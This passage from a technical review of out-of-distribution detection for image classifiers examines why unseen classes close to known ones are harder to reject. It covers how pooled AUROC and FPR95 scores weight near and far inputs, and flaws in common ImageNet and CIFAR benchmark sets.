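This case is extreme because it has only two known classes, and a network trained on many animals would have learned more about them. But the bell curves from the previous section, where the new class could be at either +1 or −1, lead to the same conclusion. A detector trained on outliers at +1 learns to reject high values, and reaches an AUROC of 76% if the new class is also at +1. If the new class is at −1, the AUROC is 24%, much worse than the 64% that plain distance achieves in both cases.

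The remedy is most promising when an operator can predict the lookalikes. For example, the makers of a mushroom app could collect pictures of poisonous species that resemble the edible ones on its list and train on them as outliers. Li and colleagues doubt that this is possible in most applications. They give the example of self-driving cars, which will certainly encounter unfamiliar objects, but different ones every time.

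### Larger networks and captioned pictures

Pretraining on a much larger collection of images can teach a network details that it wouldn't need just to tell the known classes apart. A network trained to distinguish thousands of animals may well separate malamutes from huskies, whichever breeds are among the known classes.

Li and colleagues found that larger networks narrow the gap, but slowly. Even with the largest of their 12 networks, the oracle fell more than five points short on ImageNet-OOD. The usual scores also don't capture everything the larger networks learn.

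Vision-language models such as CLIP offer another source of information, because they can compare a picture with words. The usual method compares it with the names of the known classes and applies softmax to the similarities. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, also compare it with a long list of other words. If P is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over words that describe the known classes, and N is the same sum over all the other words, the score is

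S = P / (P + N)

The constant τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. Suppose that, for a photograph of a malamute, "husky" contributes 3 to P and the remaining words contribute 1 to N. The score is 3/4, or 75%, so the photograph looks fairly familiar. If "malamute" is also on the list and adds 9 to N, the score drops to 3/13, or 23%, and the model can reject the photograph because "malamute" matches it better than "husky" does.

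ClusterMine works without the names of the known classes. It sorts the training pictures into 4,000 clusters by appearance and finds the best-matching word for each picture among about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. The most common word in each cluster then becomes a known-class word. Several clusters can share a word, so ImageNet ends up with about 1,500 words, which include 76% of the true class names.

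With a relatively small CLIP model, ViT-B, ClusterMine had an AUROC of 76.3% on SSB-hard and 84.2% on NINCO. The table compares ClusterMine's averages with those of two other CLIP-based methods. AdaNeg adjusts its list of unrelated words as OOD pictures arrive, and SynOOD trains on artificial outliers.

| Method | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | 76.7 | 96.4 |
| SynOOD | 77.6 | 96.2 |
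| ClusterMine | 80.3 | 89.6 |

ClusterMine has the smallest gap, at 9 points, compared with 20 for AdaNeg. But about two thirds of that difference comes from ClusterMine's lower far score. It scored 80.0% on Textures, where AdaNeg scored 95.7%. Its near score is no better than the best results with PLUS on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

A larger CLIP model made much more difference. With ViT-H, ClusterMine's AUROC on NINCO rose to 92.9%, and its FPR95 fell from 54% to 30%. Its AUROC was 91.5% on ImageNet-OOD, and between 93.5% and 99.0% on plants, textures and everyday photographs. This is one of the smallest gaps between near and far scores for ImageNet, and the far scores are also high. However, ViT-H wasn't tested on SSB-hard, the harder of the two near sets for the smaller model.

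Much of the improvement comes from the model. With ViT-H, softmax over the true class names reached 88.8% on NINCO without extra words. Both this version of ViT-H and DINOv2 date from 2023, so newer pretrained models may do better.

The method mainly needs a large network and a suitable list of words. When Adaloglou and colleagues tried a longer list of about 270,000 words that lacked many ImageNet class names, the average AUROC over six test sets fell from 94.6% to 92.9%. Adding the missing names raised it to 94.1%. For a specialised field such as plankton, someone might have to compile the list first.

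### Is a class still unknown after pretraining?

A malamute still counts as OOD when the known classes are husky and beagle, even if CLIP's training data included malamutes. Whether that earlier exposure makes a test unfair depends on which inputs the operator expects.

If the operator expects malamutes, a network that has trained on them will be better at rejecting them, and there is no reason to give up that advantage. Like malamutes, most pets, household objects and common plants that are new to a particular classifier already appear in photographs on the internet.

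An unrecorded species of beetle has no captioned pictures, and its name isn't in any list of words. A test with a pretrained network can therefore overestimate how well the network would reject such a species, which is why Lang and colleagues trained their network from scratch.

ClusterMine's word list gives it a second advantage. ImageNet took its class names from WordNet, and the unseen classes in SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, so WordNet includes names for those classes too. Repeating the test with these names deleted from the list would show how much the method depends on them.

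Removing the pictures from the training data is harder. Lang and colleagues could control exactly which birds their network trained on, because they used only 210,000 photographs with reliable species labels. A similar test of CLIP would require finding every malamute among billions of captioned pictures, including those captioned only "dog", and retraining the model.

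## How does pooling near and far inputs change the reported score?

Some of the methods above improve detection of near inputs but worsen it for far ones, and others do the reverse. Whether such a method looks like an improvement depends on how its testers combine the two results. Many testers report a single pooled score for near and far inputs. A pooled AUROC is the average of the near and far AUROCs, weighted by the number of inputs in each group. A detector that misses most near inputs can therefore get a high score if the test contains few of them.

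### Why a pooled AUROC is a weighted average

Suppose that a share w of the OOD inputs in a test are near and the rest are far. AUROC compares a random known input with a random OOD input. The OOD input is near with probability w, and the known input then outscores it with probability AUROC_near. Otherwise the OOD input is far, and the probability is AUROC_far. Adding the two cases gives

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC_near + (1 − w) × AUROC_far

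The rule is exact for any detector, as long as both groups are compared with the same known inputs. If there are more than two groups, each group's AUROC is weighted by its share of the pooled inputs.

In the invented scores for 20 known photographs, five malamutes and five airplanes, the known photograph scored higher in 69 of the 100 malamute pairs and 95 of the 100 airplane pairs. Pooling them gives 164 of 200 pairs, an AUROC of 82%, halfway between the two separate AUROCs. The same detector would have a pooled AUROC of 92.4% with nine airplanes for every malamute, and 71.6% with nine malamutes for every airplane.

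FPR95 obeys the same rule when it means the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. The threshold is the score that 95% of known inputs reach, so adding or removing OOD inputs doesn't move it. Each group keeps its own rate of wrong acceptances, and the pooled rate is their weighted average:

pooled FPR95 = w × FPR95_near + (1 − w) × FPR95_far

In the example, the separate rates are 80% and 20%, and the detector accepts five of the ten OOD inputs, or 50%.

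### Measures that don't follow the rule

Some researchers define FPR95 with the OOD inputs as the positives. FPR95 is then the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. This threshold depends on the OOD inputs, so it moves when the mix of near and far inputs changes.

With five malamutes, catching 95% means catching all of them. To do that, the detector must reject everything that scores 94 or less, which includes 15 of the 20 known photographs (75%). Catching all five airplanes means rejecting only three known photographs (15%). Catching all ten OOD inputs means rejecting 75% again, because the highest-scoring malamute still determines the threshold. The average of the two separate figures would be 45%.

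The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) breaks the rule for a different reason. If known inputs are the positives, precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are known. AUPR averages it over thresholds that accept more and more of the known inputs. When a detector accepts k known, n near and f far inputs,

precision = k / (k + n + f)

At a threshold of 60, the example has k = 19, n = 4 and f = 1. The precision is 83% in a test with only the malamutes, 95% with only the airplanes and 79% with both. The pooled figure is lower than either separate one, because adding OOD inputs to a test can never raise this kind of precision. The same thing happens to the full AUPR:

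| Measure, in percent | Malamutes | Airplanes | Pooled | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 69 | 95 | 82 | 82 |
| FPR95, share of OOD inputs accepted | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| FPR95, share of known inputs rejected | 75 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| AUPR, known inputs as positives | 90 | 99 | 89 | 95 |

Both versions of FPR95 are in common use. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that some papers treat known inputs as the positives, others use OOD inputs, and some don't specify the convention. They list the first version of OpenOOD in the first group, but the current version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), treats OOD inputs as the positives.

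Shin and Kim based their tests on the code of version 1.5, so their FPR95 figures probably follow its convention. If so, ViM rejects 71.3% of known pictures when it catches 95% of near inputs, and 24.9% when it catches 95% of far ones. Near inputs are harder under either convention. But under version 1.5's, an operator can't tell from the figures how many unfamiliar inputs would get through, and the weighting rule doesn't apply to those figures.

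*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) reports a measure that is easier to use. It gives TNR95, which usually means the share of OOD inputs that a detector rejects when it accepts 95% of known ones. On one of its test splits, MSP rejected 75.0% of coarse-grained OOD inputs, which are distant from the known classes, and 29.9% of fine-grained ones, which are close to them. It therefore accepted 25.0% and 70.1%. ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the picture before computing MSP, accepted 12.5% and 69.8%. For 1,000 unseen inputs, the weighting rule gives these numbers of wrong acceptances:

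| Detector | 40% near | 90% near |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 430 | 656 |
| ODIN | 354 | 641 |

If 40% of the unseen inputs are near, ODIN prevents 76 of MSP's mistakes. If 90% are near, it prevents only 15.

### Two near classes and fifteen far ones

In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, the pooled score hides a large gap in the 100-class ImageNet experiment, where Linderman and colleagues also tried the lowest-entropy score. They held out 17 classes, of which two were near (which they call fine-grained) and 15 were far (coarse-grained).

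If every held-out class contributes the same number of pictures, near inputs make up 2/17 of the OOD test, or about 12%. MSP had an AUROC of 72.47% on the near classes and 92.62% on the far ones, so the pooled figure should be

(2 × 72.47 + 15 × 92.62) / 17 = 90.25

which is the overall figure in their paper. With equal weights for the two groups, it would have been 82.55%.

A 10-point change on the near classes would move the pooled score by only 1.2 points. A detector that guessed at random on the near classes could still reach 90.25% overall by scoring 95.6% on the far ones.

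The mix of near and far inputs also affects which detector appears best. In the table below, "Mahalanobis" means the relative Mahalanobis distance. MOS sorts the known classes into groups of similar ones and gives each group an extra "other" option for inputs that don't belong to it. The last column gives near and far inputs equal weight.

| Detector | Near | Far | Overall, as printed | Equal weights |
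|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.47 | 92.62 | 90.25 | 82.55 |
| Energy | 72.76 | 95.72 | 93.02 | 84.24 |
| ODIN | 72.93 | 95.90 | 93.20 | 84.42 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.05 | 91.34 | 89.78 | 84.70 |
| MOS | 70.00 | 96.66 | 93.66 | 83.33 |

Mahalanobis is the best of the five on near classes, by 5 points, and the worst overall. MOS is the worst on near classes and the best overall. With equal weights, Mahalanobis moves from last place to first, and MOS falls to fourth. (By the weighting rule, the overall figure for MOS should be 93.52 instead of 93.66, which doesn't affect the order.)

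Two near classes are a small sample, and another pair might have produced a different order. The 2023 version of the paper partly addresses this by adding a second test with a more balanced set of held-out classes: ten fine, five medium and 15 coarse. MSP's AUROC was almost the same as before on fine classes (72.11%) and coarse classes (92.32%), and it was 71.07% on medium classes, but its overall score fell from 90.25% to 82.04%. Most of that drop comes from the different mix of classes, so comparing only the overall scores could make the second detector seem much worse than it is.

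Mahalanobis was again the best on fine classes, with 83.07% against 79.30% for energy, so its lead there wasn't just due to two classes. Overall, it went from slightly behind MSP in the first test to more than 3 points ahead in the balanced one, but energy and ODIN still beat it, at about 86.8% each to its 85.4%. The MOS results for this test are hard to use because the paper prints the same figure for the medium classes as for all classes together, which looks like a misprint.

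Linderman and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on the full ImageNet, with 229 held-out classes. MOS had the highest coarse score of the four baselines, 87.11%, but the lowest overall score, 77.32%. Most of the held-out classes were fine or medium, and MOS was weakest on the medium ones.

The weighting rule can also expose errors in published results. For the full ImageNet, the paper lists 54 fine, 101 medium and 74 coarse classes. The overall scores fit the group scores only if there are 74 fine classes and 54 coarse ones, so these two counts are probably swapped.

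On ImageNet-100, the overall scores of Linderman and colleagues' hierarchical classifiers imply that near inputs made up 15% to 18% of the pool, while the baselines' scores imply about 12%. The larger share puts the hierarchical classifiers at a disadvantage. One that scored 94.38% overall would have scored 95.64% with the baselines' mix. Readers can detect these discrepancies only because Linderman and colleagues published the group scores and class counts along with the totals.

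### Where two detectors change places

Suppose detector A is a points better on near inputs and detector B is b points better on far ones. A has the higher pooled AUROC when w × a is greater than (1 − w) × b, which means

w > b / (a + b)

The table applies this to three pairs of detectors, the first from ImageNet-100 and the other two from Shin and Kim's tests on ResNet-50. MDS++ is the Mahalanobis distance with features scaled to length one, and RMDS is the relative Mahalanobis distance without that scaling.

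| Better on near inputs | Better on far inputs | Near lead | Far lead | Near share at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (relative) | MOS | 8.1 | 5.3 | 40% |
| MSP | ViM | 4.0 | 7.4 | 65% |
| RMDS | MDS++ | 2.0 | 9.0 | 82% |

Detectors differ more on far inputs than on near ones, so a detector that is better on far inputs often leads by more than one that is better on near inputs. A pooled score then favours the detector that is better on far inputs, unless near inputs make up most of the test.

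Changing the mix of near and far inputs can reverse the order of two detectors only if one is better on near inputs and the other is better on far inputs. ASH had the best near score and the best far score of the 18 detectors on ResNet-50, so it would rank first whatever the weights.

The same calculation applies when a remedy helps one group and harms the other. Adding PLUS to MDS++ on ViT-B/16 raised the near AUROC by 1.2 points and lowered the far AUROC by 1.0. Shin and Kim's overall figure fell slightly, from 87.92% to 87.79%, but it would have risen if near inputs had made up more than about 46% of the mix.

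### Counting pictures or counting test sets

Shin and Kim's 2026 tables list near, far and overall scores for each network. The overall score is the average across five test sets, two near and three far, so near inputs have a weight of 40%. That weight comes from the number of test sets of each kind and isn't an estimate of how often a detector will encounter near inputs in use.

Averaging in this way produces one of the reversals in the table above. On ResNet-50, MDS++ has an overall AUROC of 86.96%, compared with 82.39% for RMDS, but on near inputs alone RMDS leads by 76.71% to 74.71%. Choosing by the overall column would therefore give the weaker of the two detectors for near inputs. MDS++ would be the better choice only if near inputs made up less than 82% of the mix.

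Earlier papers also combine near and far inputs. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which proposed MDS++, shows the benefit of scaling features on 44 ImageNet networks with one average over five OpenOOD test sets, though it also analyses NINCO results separately. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) reports an average alongside separate near and far results.

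Averaging test sets isn't the same as pooling their pictures. The two near sets for ImageNet differ greatly in size, with 49,000 pictures in SSB-hard and 5,879 in NINCO. An average gives both sets the same weight, so each NINCO picture counts about eight times as much as one from SSB-hard. If the pictures were pooled, SSB-hard would make up 89% of the near test. This changes the near AUROCs considerably:

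| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Average of the two sets | All near pictures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMDS | 71.45 | 81.97 | 76.71 | 72.6 |
| MDS++ | 66.42 | 82.99 | 74.71 | 68.2 |

RMDS leads MDS++ by 2.0 points when the scores are averaged and by 4.4 points when the pictures are pooled. MDS++ is better on NINCO, which neither combined figure shows.

Neither method is correct in general. Pooling weights each collection by its size, which may only reflect how many pictures its makers could find or check. Averaging stops a large collection from dominating, but the near and far weights then depend on how many collections of each kind are included. Adding another far collection to the ImageNet benchmark would reduce the near weight from 40% to 33%, even if detectors faced the same inputs in use as before.

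Some researchers report separate scores for near and far inputs instead of pooling them. Zhang and colleagues average the scores across test sets within each group and report both averages. They found that no method was consistently best across their benchmarks.

*RankOOD* (2025) also gives the score on every test set, which can matter as much as reporting near and far scores separately. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers had a far average of 66.0%. That average alone would not show an operator that the detector scored 98.2% on handwritten digits but only 42.3% on photographs of places, which is worse than guessing.

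In the same table, pooling has the opposite effect on MSP. Its AUROC was 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far sets, so including more near inputs would raise its pooled score. A high pooled score therefore does not always mean that a test contains few near inputs.

### When one figure is useful

There is a good argument for reporting a single score when the test has the same mix of near and far inputs as the intended use. An operator choosing a detector can then read the pooled FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs it will wrongly accept. With separate near and far rates, the operator would have to calculate that share.

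For example, the managers of a wildlife survey might check last year's photographs and find that nine in ten of the unseen species had a close relative among the known ones. They could then pool MSP's near and far rates from *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, using the survey's proportions as weights, and expect about 656 wrong acceptances per 1,000 animals from unseen species. A benchmark with 40% near inputs would lead them to expect only 430.

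Agreeing on a single score in advance also makes it harder for researchers to promote a new method by citing only its best result. With two groups, five test sets and several measures, most methods will rank first in at least one comparison.

Separate results can also be misleading if they use different thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. It missed 18.5% of house-number photographs when they chose the threshold for those photographs so that both kinds of error were equally frequent, but 50.9% when they used the threshold that accepted 95% of known pictures. An operator can't change the threshold to suit each kind of unfamiliar input before it arrives. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend using one threshold for every OOD test set and choosing it without looking at any of them.

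Following that advice doesn't require a pooled score. If all groups use the same threshold, set on known inputs, readers can calculate the pooled rate for any mix by weighting each group's rate by its share of the inputs. They can't recover the separate rates from the pooled rate, because many pairs of near and far rates give the same pooled rate.

Researchers should therefore publish the group scores and the weights even when they have good reason to emphasise one figure. The near share was about 12% in one of Linderman and colleagues' tests and is 40% in Shin and Kim's average. There is no reason to expect either share in a particular forest or factory. The mix can also change after deployment, for instance if a bird survey moves to a region where many species are new but most genera are known.

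A pooled rate also counts all wrong acceptances equally, though some may do more harm than others. Suppose that only 10% of unfamiliar inputs are near, but accepting one does 20 times as much harm as accepting a far input, as it might for a poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible one. With MSP's acceptance rates of 70.1% for near inputs and 25.0% for far inputs, the pooled rate is about 30%, and near inputs account for about 24% of the wrong acceptances but 86% of the expected harm.

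## Do near test sets measure what they claim to?

The usefulness of separate scores for near and far inputs depends on how the two groups are divided. Researchers use three different criteria for calling an unseen class "near": it is close to a known class in a taxonomy, it looks like one, or existing detectors have trouble rejecting it. If husky is a known class, malamute meets all three. Many test sets meet only one or two, and only closeness in a taxonomy is directly relevant to whether a known parent makes a new class harder to reject.

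The third reason makes the claim circular. If "near" means "hard to reject", near inputs are harder to reject whatever their classes are. Defining "near" this way can also put the wrong inputs in the near group. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced the NINCO test set, also tested detectors on synthetic images that any detector should reject. With ConvNeXt, a modern image network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, so these blank images would count as near inputs for those detectors.

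### Where OpenOOD draws the line

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues counted a test set as far if its style was obviously different from that of the training data. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the near sets include small pictures of clothing, because the backgrounds look alike. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the same clothing pictures are a far set.

For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by content. Near images show specific objects, as the training images do, and far images show digits, textures or scenes. Apples and bottles are therefore near inputs for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals and vehicles. For ImageNet, the researchers found the 1,000 classes too diverse to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how well detectors did on each one.

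This moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which were near sets in 2022, into the far group, although their classes were no less related to ImageNet's than before. A later survey, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), describes OpenOOD's near sets as "semantically similar but unseen classes", which a reader could easily take to mean classes that are related in a taxonomy.

The table shows how much higher the far AUROC is than the near one in Zhang and colleagues' results, in points:

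| Known classes | Basis for the grouping | MSP gap | ViM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Content | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Content | −2.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | Detectors' results | 9.2 | 20.6 |

All 19 detectors tested on a standard ImageNet network did worse on the near sets than on the far ones, but on CIFAR-100 at least seven of 20 did better on the near sets. The way test sets are grouped can't explain the whole difference between these results, because the ImageNet tests also use a different network, larger pictures and more classes. But sorting test sets by average score and calling the lowest ones near will always produce an average gap.

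The ImageNet results are still informative, because the sorting doesn't guarantee a gap for every detector, or for detectors that came later. SSB-hard, one of the two near sets, is also based on a taxonomy, though this is less true of NINCO, whose classes Bitterwolf and colleagues picked partly for being challenging.

### Adding up distances in the ImageNet tree

SSB-hard is part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced in *Open-Set Recognition*. They measured the distance between two classes by counting the edges on the path between them in ImageNet's class tree. For each candidate class outside the 1,000 known ones, they added up its distances to all 1,000. They sorted the candidates by this total and chose 1,000 for a hard set and 1,000 for an easy one.

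The total can disagree with hop distance, which depends only on the closest known relatives. Suppose the known classes are nine dog breeds and a truck:

```
object (root)
├── animal
│   ├── dog
│   │   └── nine breeds   known
│   └── cat
│       └── tabby         unseen
└── vehicle
    ├── truck             known
    └── car               unseen
```

The car is one hop from a known class, because truck is its sibling. Its distance is 2 to the truck and 5 to each of the nine dogs, for a total of 47. The tabby is two hops away, but its distance is 4 to each dog and 5 to the truck, for a total of only 41, so it ranks as the nearer class. SSB-hard therefore favours branches of the tree with many known classes. Unseen classes in those branches usually, but not always, have close relatives among the known ones.

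With the maximum logit, the AUROC was 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. Both sets come from the same large ImageNet collection, so a difference in photographic style probably explains little of this gap. When Vaze and colleagues drew the unseen classes at random, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

### Relatives that look different, and strangers that look alike

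A taxonomy can also be a poor guide to appearance, as Wallin and colleagues found with the clocks and computers in the ImageNet tree. If analog clocks are a known class and digital clocks are not, a digital clock is a near input because the two classes are siblings, but its glowing digits look little like a dial and may be easy to reject. A computer keyboard is nine edges away from a laptop, which makes it a distant input when laptops are a known class, yet nearly every picture of an open laptop shows a keyboard.

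Both mismatches make the measured gap too small, since they put easy inputs in the near group and hard ones in the far group. Wallin and colleagues rearranged the tree to follow appearance, which suits their purpose of naming the right parent but would weaken a test of whether a shared parent makes a new class harder to reject. If classes are grouped under a parent because they look alike, such a test mainly shows that detectors confuse similar-looking things.

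The familiarity hypothesis predicts the same thing, since a class's place in the tree matters only if siblings tend to share features. New classes with a known parent should therefore be harder to reject on average, though not in every case. The pattern should hold well for birds or dog breeds and poorly for timepieces.

Vaze and colleagues measured the effect of appearance more directly on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, each labelled for 312 visual attributes such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They compared the attributes of each unseen species with those of 100 known ones. With the maximum logit, the AUROC was 88.3% for the least similar species and 79.3% for the rest. All the unseen species are birds, like the known ones, so appearance makes a difference of 9 points even when every input has a known ancestor below the root.

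Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (*ImageNet-OOD*, 2023) found more cases where the tree doesn't match the pictures. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in the tree, but nearly all the pictures for both show a diver wearing an aqualung. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't an ancestor of "cattle". To avoid such confusion, they left out every class under "organism" and spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand from the rest.

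The resulting test set, ImageNet-OOD, is much cleaner than its predecessors, but it contains no animals or plants. Yang and colleagues also deliberately left out some close relatives by excluding the unseen classes in any branch with only one known class. For example, if the only known classes are dog and vehicle, they would not count a cat as clearly new, because the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. This rule removes cases like the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. Results on ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues treat as a near set, therefore provide little evidence about new animal species or breeds.

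### Far sets in a different style

A difference in style between a far set and the training data raises the far score and makes the gap look too large.

In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, newer detectors, including ViM and the energy score, responded more strongly to a change of style than to a change of class. Yang and colleagues compared new classes in ImageNet's usual style with known classes in unusual styles, such as cartoons and sketches. To compare groups at similar distances from ImageNet, they used a separate network trained without ImageNet to measure how far each picture was from its closest ImageNet picture. In one test, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still gave the same label, but the picture dropped sharply in the rankings of two detectors, by 38% for ViM.

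MSP was less sensitive to style than the newer detectors. That may be one reason ViM's gap on ImageNet is more than twice MSP's.

### Random splits

Many open-set researchers avoid the problem of style by randomly dividing one collection into known and unknown classes. For CIFAR-10, the usual split is six known classes and four unknown ones. If cat is unknown, six of the other nine classes are known, so the chance that dog is known is 6/9, or 67%. In the other third of these splits, the classifier hasn't been trained on dogs either, so a cat is much less likely to closely resemble a known class.

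The score for such a split averages over easy and hard classes in proportions set by chance. It will usually be too optimistic for near inputs, for the same reason that a pooled score is. Vaze and colleagues object on similar grounds to another common test, in which a network learns four classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and the unknown inputs include bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. A detector could do well on this test by using some crude difference between the pictures.

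### Known classes among the unknown

Some test sets contain pictures of classes that a detector should accept. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. In Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the pictures showed a known class. The figure was 41.6% for SSB-hard and 53.4% for its easy counterpart.

Some supposedly new classes overlap with known ones. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has "hay". SSB includes "rainbow lorikeet", although "lorikeet" is a known class. In other cases, an image of a new class also contains a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife.

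A detector that correctly accepts these pictures gets the blame for missing an OOD input, so the FPR95 comes out too high. These are Bitterwolf and colleagues' figures for MSP on a ResNet-50, in percent, before and after they removed the faulty pictures:

| Test set | Share with a known class | FPR95, all pictures | FPR95, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 73.1 | 58.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 63.7 | 58.3 |
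| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5 | 51.0 | 49.9 |

Before cleaning, Places looks 11 points harder than OpenImage-O. Afterwards it is 4 points easier.

The fault hurts good detectors most. An ideal detector would treat every picture with a known object as an ordinary known picture and rank all the others lower. On Places, at the usual threshold, it would accept 95% of the 59.5% of pictures that contain a known object, for an FPR95 of 57%. On SSB-easy, its AUROC would be 0.534 × 50 + 0.466 × 100 = 73%. The maximum logit scored 78.7% there, more than this ideal detector could reach. It must have given many of the faulty pictures lower scores than ordinary known ones, and those low scores count as successes on the test. The known object may have been small or in the background in those pictures.

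The effect on the gap depends on which group contains more of these pictures. In the standard ImageNet test, SSB-hard, a near set, is the worst affected, so the fault probably makes the gap look too large. Within SSB, the easy set is worse affected than the hard one, so the measured 6-point difference between them is probably too small. Places isn't one of OpenOOD's far sets for ImageNet, but it belongs to an older group of four test sets that many researchers still use, as Adaloglou and colleagues noted in 2025.

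Removing the known objects doesn't make near inputs easy to reject. Every picture in NINCO was checked individually, but the best detector tested, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly confusing them with sea lions, a known class. It also accepted 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seal pictures contain enough information to identify the animal, because a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of them correctly.

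### Unknown classes in the training data

A test can have the opposite fault if the network has already trained on the supposedly unknown classes. This should make near inputs look too easy to reject, and the gap between near and distant inputs too small. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer did better on their ImageNet sets than its accuracy predicted, and noted that its pretraining had included classes from both sets. They avoided pretraining on ImageNet for the bird, car and aircraft tests because its classes overlap with theirs.

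The advantage of pretraining on ImageNet-21K may come less from its overlap with the test classes than from its breadth. Bitterwolf and colleagues divided the NINCO classes into those that also appear in ImageNet-21K and those that don't. With the Mahalanobis distance, this pretraining lowered a vision transformer's average FPR95 by 34 points on the overlapping classes and 25 points on the others. For ConvNeXt, the reductions were 14 and 28 points. One of the two groups has only nine classes, so the difference between the groups isn't reliable for either model.

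A more damaging mistake is to take a class from the classifier's own training list and call it unknown. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake in a test based on the Tobacco collection of scanned documents. The test used memos as the near input because they resemble the other documents. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data for familiar documents still included them.

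The detector switches off parts of the network, records how the features change, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from the changes. Its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance, so it typically rated memos as more familiar than the known documents. That was the right answer to the wrong question. Balachandran then deleted memos from the training data and retrained the network:

| AUROC, in percent | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
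|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 32.6 | 91.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the features | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4 | 92.4 |
| Linear classifier trained with the answers | 100.0 | 98.5 |

The last row suggests that comparing detectors with a linear classifier that uses the labels can catch the mistake. If the network has trained on a class, it has usually learned to separate that class from the others, so the linear classifier reaches almost 100% while every real detector does badly. If the class is new and hard, the linear classifier tends to score lower too. For a properly held-out newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, detectors scored between 51% and 60%, and the linear classifier reached only 88%.

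Balachandran applied this check to 24 standard pairs of known and OOD sets. It flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the near set, which he attributes to real difficulty rather than a leak. The mistake makes near inputs look much harder to reject than they are, but it doesn't seem to explain the gap on the usual benchmarks.

### Detectors that learn to recognise the data set

Some detectors are fitted using OOD images, and their developers normally test them on other images from the same OOD set. This prevents the detector from just memorising images, but it can still learn what that particular collection looks like.

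Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. They fitted each detector twice. The first time, it trained on half of an OOD set and they tested it on the other half. The second time, it trained on the other OOD sets in the benchmark and had no access to the one used for testing. The difference between the two scores is the part of the result that depends on having trained on the same collection. The table shows average AUROCs in percent:

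| Detector | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, new set | ImageNet, same set | ImageNet, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted to OOD data | 80.8 | 80.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Linear classifier on the features | 94.5 | 74.7 | 98.9 | 91.7 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting seems to add almost 14 points, but on a new collection it does 6 points worse than a simple score that uses no OOD data. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain remains.

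Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distances to all the known classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. Sorting removes the information about which class is at which distance, and the second detector's scores depended much less on having trained on the same collection. The number of parameters is therefore not the main reason for the inflated scores. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set, as many researchers do, caused no inflation.

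These averages combine near and far sets, so they don't show how the gap between the two changes. Far sets in a distinctive style probably give a fitted detector more to recognise, which would widen the gap. The finding also affects Li and colleagues' oracle, which they trained and tested on the same OOD set. Its scores may be higher than any detector could reach on a new source, so its failure to separate the harder sets cleanly is stronger evidence that those sets are difficult.

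### Which evidence for the gap holds up?

In the most convincing test, researchers would decide which inputs count as near before running any detector, take known and unknown classes from one collection, and train the network from scratch without OOD data. The bird and insect results from iNat2021 meet all three conditions, and biologists drew up the tree without regard to image classifiers. The main weakness, plants in the background, affects only the most distant group.

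Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, found the same order for aircraft. They held out whole manufacturers, such as de Havilland, then families such as the Airbus A340, and finally single variants such as the Boeing 737-400. Every method they tried was worse at rejecting variants than at rejecting manufacturers, although all the photographs came from one collection. A similar test with satellite pictures of ships gave the same result. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes aircraft and ships, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence from birds. It still avoids the circular definition and most differences in style.

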